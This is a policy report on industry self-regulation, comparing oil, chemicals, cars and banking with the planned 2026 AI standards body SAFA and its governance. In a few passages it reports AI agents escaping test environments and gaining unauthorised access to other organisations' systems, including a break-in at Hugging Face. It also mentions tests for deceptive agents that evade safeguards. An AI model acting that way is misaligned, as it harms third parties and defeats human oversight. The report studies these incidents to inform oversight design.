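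Four major oil companies did commit $1 billion to disaster response through the Marine Well Containment Company, a non-profit that would capture up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a blown-out well. The commission welcomed it but noted that the system was designed for a repeat of the last disaster. It would not have worked on a well like Ixtoc, off Mexico, where the rig collapsed on top of the well in 1979. The commission also feared that research funding would not last. The industry had promised to fund better ways of cleaning up spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, but its commitment weakened as memory of the accident faded.

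### Responsible Care and pollution

Researchers have studied the chemical industry's response to its own worst disaster, at Bhopal in 1984, much more closely. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Jennifer Nash, who studies environmental codes, observes that trade associations have acted as regulators only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership.

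Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, and one code covered process safety. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

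King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same industry. On this measure, members of the programme improved more slowly than other firms.

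Part of the gap could have come from other differences between the two groups, since firms that polluted more were more likely to join. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

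King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two points among members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had improved overall mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

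Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influence a firm's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the Responsible Care programme then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the programme, for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change relative to those of similar plants outside the programme, membership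 is a plausible cause.

By this method, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The exact figure is uncertain. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, found an increase of 7–9% in some analyses and no significant change in others. The estimate would also be wrong if Dow used what it had learned in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana. But none of these analyses found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

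### Responsible Care and accidents

Responsible Care was created after the Bhopal disaster, but the two pollution studies measured routine emissions, so neither can show whether the programme made another such disaster less likely. In the best-known evaluation of the programme, King and Lenox reasonably chose to measure emissions, partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance.

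*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation in the Responsible Care programme cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 a year.

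The larger estimate should be treated with caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides for a talk by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit depends on a model's prediction that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The same approach predicts 6.70 accidents related to process safety or to breaches of the codes, which can't be right because these are a subset of all accidents. The main results are also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

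Still, this study is the best evidence that the programme did some good. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. These accidents are far smaller than Bhopal, but an explosion that kills one worker can share causes with one that kills hundreds. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that members worked harder on accidents than on pollution because accidents raise a company's insurance and liability costs, while cutting legal emissions often brings no financial return. If they are right, Responsible Care worked best where members already had a financial reason to act.

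Outsiders had doubts about whether members followed the codes at all. In 1998 a consumer group contacted members' facilities and found only 25% willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In 2002 the association approved a rule that members must obtain certification from an outside auditor, and it made this compulsory from 2005. King credits his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme, citing a federal report, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

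Researchers have found little evidence that third-party certification made up for the lack of enforcement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The second study could have missed a moderate benefit because serious accidents are rare. The first is less likely to have done so, since every plant in the data reports its emissions each year. One possible reason for these results is that the auditors certified companies' management practices, and a company can have the right procedures and still pollute.

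A 2014 paper by Li and colleagues also found that members had no significant safety advantage between 1995 and 2010. The programme may have prevented accidents mainly in its first years, while Bhopal was still fresh in executives' minds, or other companies may have caught up.

### Drivers and car design

Before 1966, the main American traffic-safety groups neglected a harm that was common and already evident. About 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads by then, but the groups mostly treated this as a problem of bad driving and bad roads, and paid much less attention to the design of cars.

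The car industry helped pay for this definition. In 1937 manufacturers set up the Automotive Safety Foundation, which supported driver education, traffic policing and better highways. Its allies included the National Safety Council, which published the country's best-known accident statistics. The foundation and its allies promoted the "three Es" of engineering (mainly of roads), education and enforcement. An official who followed this approach would look for the cause of a crash and overlook how the car itself injured the driver, for example when the steering column went through the driver's chest.

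Researchers had been asking the second question since the 1940s, when Hugh DeHaven started a programme at Cornell University to study what injures people in crashes. His group found that car doors burst open and threw people out, and that hard dashboards and rigid steering columns killed people in crashes they could have survived. Ford and Chrysler helped to fund the work. For 1956 Ford advertised stronger door latches, a safer steering wheel and optional seat belts, but Chevrolet outsold it that year and many executives concluded that safety didn't sell. Individual companies were ahead of the industry's joint bodies on safety for a while, until competition gave them a reason to stop.

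Ralph Nader attacked both the manufacturers and what he called the traffic safety establishment in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. The Automobile Manufacturers Association offered voluntary standards in the spring of 1966, then accepted federal ones once it was clear that Congress would not settle for less. The resulting law empowered the federal government to set safety standards for cars. The US road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

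The older approach was partly right. Drunk or reckless drivers did cause many crashes, and deaths per mile had roughly halved between 1940 and 1966. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, although most later researchers found a much smaller effect. But a coalition funded by carmakers had spent three decades on the parts of the problem that did not require carmakers to change their cars.

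### Banks' own risk models

Banking regulators had problems with a measure called value-at-risk. A bank's 99% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that its losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding over a given period. It condenses thousands of investments into one number, but it doesn't measure how large the losses could be in the remaining 1% of cases.

Suppose position A has a 2% chance of losing $1 million. Position B has a 1.5% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion.

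| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than $1m | 0% | 0.5% |
| 99% value-at-risk | $1m | $1m |
| Expected loss | 2% × $1m = $20,000 | 1.5% × $1m + 0.5% × $1bn = $5.015m |
| Average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases | $0.8m | About $201m |

Both positions have the same value-at-risk because each has less than a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million. But B's expected loss is about 250 times as large. If B also earns slightly more in normal times, a bank that controls risk only by value-at-risk will prefer B.

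Industry groups helped bring value-at-risk into regulation. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers, officials and economists, recommended it to banks in a 1993 study of derivatives. That year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on common rules, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Banks objected that the formula was cruder than their own models and gave them no incentive to improve those models. In 1996 the committee agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk models, with supervisors' approval.

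The Basel Committee is not an industry body, and it did not rely only on what banks told it. It required banks to hold capital of at least three times their value-at-risk and to run separate tests of extreme events. It also made banks count the days on which losses exceeded the model's figure, with no penalty for up to four such days in 250.

These safeguards do not distinguish well between A and B. Tripling the value-at-risk gives $3 million for each. If the chances in the example are daily, B would exceed its value-at-risk on one or two days in a typical year and would have about a 99% chance of staying within the limit of four. The test counts those days but ignores how much the bank loses on them.

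In 2001 academics including Jon Danielsson and Charles Goodhart warned the Basel Committee that banks' models underestimated the chance of many assets losing value together. In 2007 UBS, a Swiss bank, lost $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments. It had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses on some of the largest investments, but its risk systems treated them as fully hedged, so they added almost nothing to its value-at-risk, an estimate of potential losses. That was UBS's own error, but regulators had let banks use their own models to determine how much capital the banks needed.

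In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to assess how a sharp fall in house prices would affect them.

Value-at-risk was only one of several causes of banks' losses in the financial crisis, many of which came from ordinary loans or from running out of cash. The Basel Committee has since decided to base capital requirements on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases instead of value-at-risk. By that measure, B is about 250 times as risky as A. The United States, Britain and the European Union all missed the committee's 2023 deadline for applying the change. Even the new measure works only if someone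 knows that the $1 billion loss is possible. A model based on a few good years of data could rate A and B the same.

### The shared pattern and its exceptions

| Industry | What individual firms did | What the coalition did | What the usual measure missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | BP treated fewer injuries as proof of safety; three firms mishandled the Deepwater Horizon well | API wrote weak standards and fought compulsory safety systems | Explosions and blowouts |
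| Chemicals | Members joined and assessed themselves | The association required procedures, but for years did not check them | Large accidents |
| Cars | Ford and Chrysler funded crash research; Ford briefly advertised safety | Industry-funded groups emphasised drivers and roads | Injuries caused by car design |
| Banking | UBS and others trusted flawed models | Industry groups promoted value-at-risk; regulators adopted it | The size of the worst losses |

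The oil and banking cases are the most alike. In both, companies judged the risk of rare, large losses by their frequent, small ones, and officials relied on the industry's own standards or models. People outside the coalition had also described the danger early enough for someone to have raised the issue. British regulators had required safety systems offshore for well over a decade, and academics had published their criticism of banks' models six years before the crisis.

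American power companies also followed a voluntary plan by their own industry group after political opposition blocked the regulation of toxic ash from coal plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduced its involvement. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

The injuries that the car coalition neglected were among the most common in the country, so the neglect can't be explained simply by routine harms crowding out rare ones. The car and oil coalitions both preferred remedies that cost their members little, and that preference can leave common harms neglected as well as catastrophes.

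Responsible Care is an exception. It probably did not reduce routine pollution, but it may have reduced serious accidents, at least in its early years. API's indicators for refineries and the oil companies' containment system are also examples of industry bodies working on catastrophic risks, though all three efforts came after a disaster.

An AI company could repeat BP's mistake by treating a fall in offensive replies as evidence that its model is less likely to help someone attack a power grid.

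## Who would set the agenda of the self-regulatory body planned in 2026?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably control most of the early agenda of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), because they are planning it without a government supervisor. They first wanted it to have federal oversight. Other designs would give officials or independent board members more control over the agenda, and some members of Congress want a government regulator instead.

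### How the plan developed

In June 2026 the US government froze access to Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal reported that OpenAI changed its next model at the government's request before releasing it, and that both companies thought officials had overreacted. President Trump had already signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026).

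On 25 June 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. Google modeled it partly on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid.

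Google's proposed organisation would deal with risks from the most capable models, mainly cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Existing laws, with some changes, would cover everyday uses of AI such as chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. That is fair, but handling routine harms separately doesn't have to mean neglecting them. Google also asked for federal rules on how chatbots treat children and on labelling AI-generated content.

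Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. He had spent months before that briefing the administration, rival developers and European officials, so the idea had already been through much of what Kingdon called softening up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

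Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. According to the article, which Claims Journal republished, it was still unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that progress had stopped by 28 August. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had each argued against the plan to Trump. They preferred light regulation, and they also worried about who would sit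 on the new body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The federal version therefore stalled partly because of a dispute over who would control it.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the body's provisional name, SAFA, and the plan to proceed without the government. The fullest account of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

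There was no sign of a formal launch of SAFA by early December. Established outlets had reported only plans, although one news aggregator said it had launched in October.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and so did Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, whose leaders had helped stall the federal plan. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of safeguards for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

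- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. It creates no legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

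At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of the commitments, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should have announced how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to use these dates to check whether the companies have taken the first steps, but will still know little about the quality of the audits.

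Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, so six audits could cover six different sets of dangers. SAFA could help by writing a common standard, but the accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings, with Meta and Nvidia taking part from the beginning, could become a rival to SAFA.

### Six powers over the agenda

A self-regulatory body can influence which risks count without publishing a list of priorities. Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for dividing up the relevant powers. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, wants Congress to create a body with compulsory membership and a strong supervisor.

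| Power | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining "frontier" | The body | SAFA | The government supervisor, with advice from the body |
| Choosing tests | The body, at first in consultation with developers | SAFA sets standards; it may also run tests | The body's technical staff; the supervisor approves rules |
| Certifying auditors | The body encourages outside auditors; no certification scheme described | SAFA | The body's own enforcement staff carry out audits |
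| Defining reportable incidents | Not specified | SAFA | Not specified; companies' safety officers can report new risks to the board |
| Appointing the board | Independent majority; appointment process not specified | Undecided | Developers elect industry members; independent members need support from both sides |
| Ordering a rule on a neglected subject | Not specified | No supervisor to order one | The supervisor, which can write the rule itself if necessary |

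#### Defining the frontier

The definition of a frontier model determines which companies the body covers. Thomas would have the supervisor write the definition because it also determines who pays the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules. Established companies would have an interest in writing it to suit themselves. Under the SAFA plan, the body would write it. According to 李, the planners don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but could include them later if their models become capable enough.

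Thomas and Google would both start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, then switch to a measure of what a model can do. The amount of computing is easy to check, but a better-designed model could be more dangerous than one that took more computing to train.

Hassabis would use benchmarks and update them regularly to keep pace with AI. Raising the score that triggers review could leave dangerous models unreviewed. Suppose that a model with a score of 60 on a biology test can give real help to a terrorist, and that the best model scores 60 this year and 80 next year. If the body raises its threshold from 60 to 80, a model that scores 70 next year will not be reviewed, even though it is more dangerous than anything the body reviewed this year. A threshold fixed at 60 would catch that model, but would cover more developers every year, probably including some of the start-ups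 that Hassabis wants to exempt.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which models are covered. Google would measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June for compulsory audits in four areas, which Coin Insider lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A model that was exceptionally good at automating AI research could in principle fall outside Google's definition, though it would probably also be good at hacking.

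#### Choosing the tests

Hassabis proposes testing for cyber and biological dangers, and for agents that deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

A month is enough time to ask a model hundreds of questions about viruses, but not to find out whether students who use the model lose the ability to write, or whether an agent behaves differently after working for half a year. The time limit would therefore shift attention to risks that can be tested quickly, whatever the board thought was important.

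Developers would also help write the first tests and could train their models to do well on them. Hassabis recognises this problem and wants the body to eventually create tests that companies have not seen. Until the body has the staff to do that, it will depend on developers' views of what to test for.

The SAFA working group is still discussing whether SAFA should run tests itself or only support outside testers. The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership; its director resigned in July after about three months in the job (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). If CAISI remains weak, officials may rely on SAFA's tests instead of their own.

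#### Certifying auditors

SAFA would set requirements for auditors' expertise, technical capacity and security, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*. This would stop a company from hiring an unqualified firm and claiming that its model had passed an independent test. But if SAFA requires every audit team to include a cybersecurity specialist and doesn't require an expert on deceptive behaviour, auditors will probably find more security flaws than signs of deception.

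Google suggests that established audit firms start with an annual check of whether a company has followed its own safety procedures. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before they finalised the report. The report would go confidentially to the self-regulatory body. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and encourage companies to fix problems, but outside researchers could not check whether the audits were overlooking a danger. The chemical industry's experience is also discouraging, since researchers found little evidence that outside certification of management practices made Responsible Care more effective.

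Thomas would instead have the body's own enforcement staff examine how developers select data, train their models and monitor them after release. The staff would also examine models that only a developer's employees use. A separate technical staff would design the tests, so the enforcement staff would have less reason to defend the existing list.

#### Defining a serious incident

In July, during a safety test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. SAFA would set common criteria for which such incidents are serious and what companies should disclose about them.

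Suppose that in one year 100 agents try to leave their test environments, and one of them damages another organisation's systems. Officials will hear about one incident if companies report only cases of damage, and about 100 if they report every attempt. If the underlying problem then doubled, the number of damage cases would rise from one to two, which could easily be chance, while the number of attempts would rise from 100 to 200, which almost certainly wouldn't be.

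A broad definition would therefore give officials much better information about precursors to a catastrophe. It would also make the companies look worse, and a firm that searched carefully for attempted escapes would report more of them than a careless one. The founders might reasonably worry about misleading headlines, but they could address this by publishing industry totals and giving each company's figures to an official supervisor, which SAFA as planned does not have.

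### Who sits on the board, and who pays?

Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent. He wanted leading scientists to sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Thomas thinks that skill in questioning powerful companies matters more than scientific fame, and compares the ideal member to an activist investor.

An independent majority gives only limited protection against industry control of a board. FINRA's board has 12 public members and ten from industry. If all 22 vote, a motion needs 12 votes, so industry members who vote together need only two public members to join them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a related concern, "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest that gradually shift the board's focus.

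Thomas adds further protections. The developers would elect the industry members, so that no company could count on a seat. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Every new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members, and the supervisor could veto a candidate.

The approval rule should produce independent members whom companies respect, but it also lets the industry members block anyone they dislike. A scientist known for warning about a danger the companies preferred to ignore might never get a seat. The supervisor's veto wouldn't help, because it can only reject candidates. Letting a public-interest group appoint one or two members would partly fix this. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for such groups and for allied governments, and protecting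 money for work on privacy and other rights. They argue that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

The working group has discussed several people who could influence SAFA's priorities. Candidates for chief executive, chair and other posts have included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of them. Barnes and Christiano both have long experience with catastrophic risk, but their influence would depend on whether SAFA had to act on their advice and who could dismiss them.

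Funding creates a similar problem. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of it, because testing needs expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers would allow only non-industry money to pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but would have to promise several years of funding and access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

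Thomas proposes funding the body through a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge. The body would depend less on any one developer, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power and would still provide a large share of its income. The legal limits would at least prevent them from cutting its budget after a decision they disliked.

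### What supervisors have done for brokers and electricity

FINRA and NERC both have government supervisors with some power over their agendas. The SEC can add to or delete from FINRA's rules, though Thomas notes it rarely does. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but it can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. Thomas would combine the two powers by letting the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry body failed to produce a good one.

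FERC has used its power to get NERC to address rare dangers. In May 2013 it ordered NERC to write standards for solar storms, which can disrupt electricity supplies over a wide area. No mandatory standard covered them at the time. The next year, after a gun attack on a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical attacks, and NERC met the deadline. FERC didn't approve the main solar storm standard until 2016, and even then it asked for further changes.

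The power to order a rule is useful only if the supervisor uses it. In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, but for the next decade NERC relied mainly on voluntary guidance. In February 2021, Texas plants froze again, millions of people lost power and more than 200 died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

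A self-regulatory body that takes a narrow view of its remit can overlook a large risk, as FINRA did. Its 2009 review found that staff had received repeated warnings, starting in 2003 under its predecessor, about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford. They did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their authority. Stanford's fraud came to about $7 billion. The SEC had also suspected him for years without stopping him. An AI body that covered only cyber and CBRN risks could similarly fail to pursue early signs of some other danger.

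Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient with its members. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply fully. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, and a power it doesn't use is unlikely to deter brokers. According to Kahn, the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 qualified, but that count may be too high because SLCG relied on public records and advises law firms in disputes with brokers.

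A more active supervisor also has drawbacks. Kevin Frazier's *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) describes how Congress expanded the SEC's authority over self-regulatory bodies in 1975 after finding gaps in their work. The SEC has since taken over more and more of the important decisions. The US Constitution also limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, for example, an appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

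Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off between an AI body's power and its speed. A body that could keep a model off the market would need close government supervision, which would slow it down. SAFA would avoid this constitutional problem because it would have no legal power over anyone.

### Objections

#### The "cartel" charge

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that a complex certification process would be harder for start-ups than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have large legal and security teams.

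The charge is stronger against some of the proposed activities than others. A shared test for knowledge of biological weapons does little to limit competition, especially if any company can use it. But Hassabis suggests that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could raise prices and protect the leading companies, and would ordinarily risk breaking antitrust law.

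Two free-market organisations have asked for clearer rules. In February, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department requested comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. In reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for "safe harbors", which would protect companies from antitrust claims over specified work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about joint safety testing and standards. Thomas wants Congress to write an exemption into law. In the meantime, he suggests the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can also protect companies from antitrust liability.

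The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees little sign of a cartel among AI developers so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he said in August that competition among them looked healthy and that he worried more about chips, energy and construction. His view weakens Gomez's charge as a description of the present market. It also supports keeping any exemption narrow, because a broad one could damage that competition. Testing and incident reporting need much less protection than a joint slowdown, which officials could approve case by case.

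#### No means of enforcement

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has said how SAFA would enforce its standards. Companies could also leave, or never join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta didn't join, every member would have a competitor that didn't have to follow the rules.

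Supporters of starting voluntarily reply that the tests need to improve before they become compulsory. This is sensible, because a bad compulsory test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical argument but wants independent audits and a precise timetable for moving to mandatory rules. But without a timetable, a company that disliked a test could keep arguing that the test needed more work.

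The government could give SAFA's standards some force without a new law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow standards approved by CAISI. Companies that wanted government contracts would then have a reason to comply, and CAISI would gain some influence over the agenda by choosing which standards to approve.

#### An agency that can block releases

Amodei would go further and create a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a dangerous model. Altman prefers an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Their companies still joined Google in planning SAFA, so they presumably see it as a first step or better than nothing.

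A government agency could act on a danger even if the companies didn't agree that it was serious. Congress could also hold it to account more easily. But the agency might struggle to recruit people who could recognise the danger. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress doesn't allow agencies to pay. The president can also now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new administration could quickly change an agency's priorities. The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing's employees when it approved the 737 MAX.

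Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies, each specialising in different risks under an agency that already knew the subject. One body might study biological threats under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define frontier models and set minimum requirements for testing, and the government would either make decisions to block a model or promptly review them. This would stop one board from controlling the whole agenda, but no existing department is an obvious fit for loss of control. Unless CAISI took it on, it could get less attention than risks that already had an agency.

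### The bills in Congress

Congress could decide who holds these powers, but it hasn't yet passed a law to do so. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed in June that CAISI become the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

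*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Officials would therefore have the final say over which dangers justified stopping a release, but the proposals differ in how much officials could shape companies' safety work before then.

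Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which would probably leave developers more freedom to choose what their safety plans cover. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have to decide which risks to examine for every such model, instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

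The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice dangers that no test covered. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability would give companies a financial reason to look for such dangers, even ones officials had never named, at least where the damage would not exceed what they could pay. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

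Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A judge would decide what counted as catastrophic, and officials would find it hard to act against a danger that grew slowly.

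## How can one tell whether a coalition made a difference?

A researcher has to ask separately whether the agenda changed, whether the coalition caused the change, and whether safety improved. If SAFA opens in 2027 and officials then spend more time on biological weapons, they might have done so anyway, though its founders may take the credit and its critics may call it capture. The change also might not make anyone safer.

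### Did the agenda change?

A simple measure is a risk's share of attention:

*share of attention = items about the risk ÷ all items on the agenda*

A researcher could measure an agency's attention to catastrophic risks by counting its reports, tests, hearings or hours of staff time. Suppose the agency publishes 40 documents on AI in a year: ten on fraud, four on biological weapons, six on cyberattacks and 20 on general testing methods. The share that counts as work on catastrophic risks depends on how the researcher classifies the documents.

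| Coding rule | Catastrophic risks' share |
|---|---|
| Count only biological weapons | 4/40 = 10% |
| Count cyberattacks too | 10/40 = 25% |
| Count cyberattacks and leave out general methods | 10/20 = 50% |

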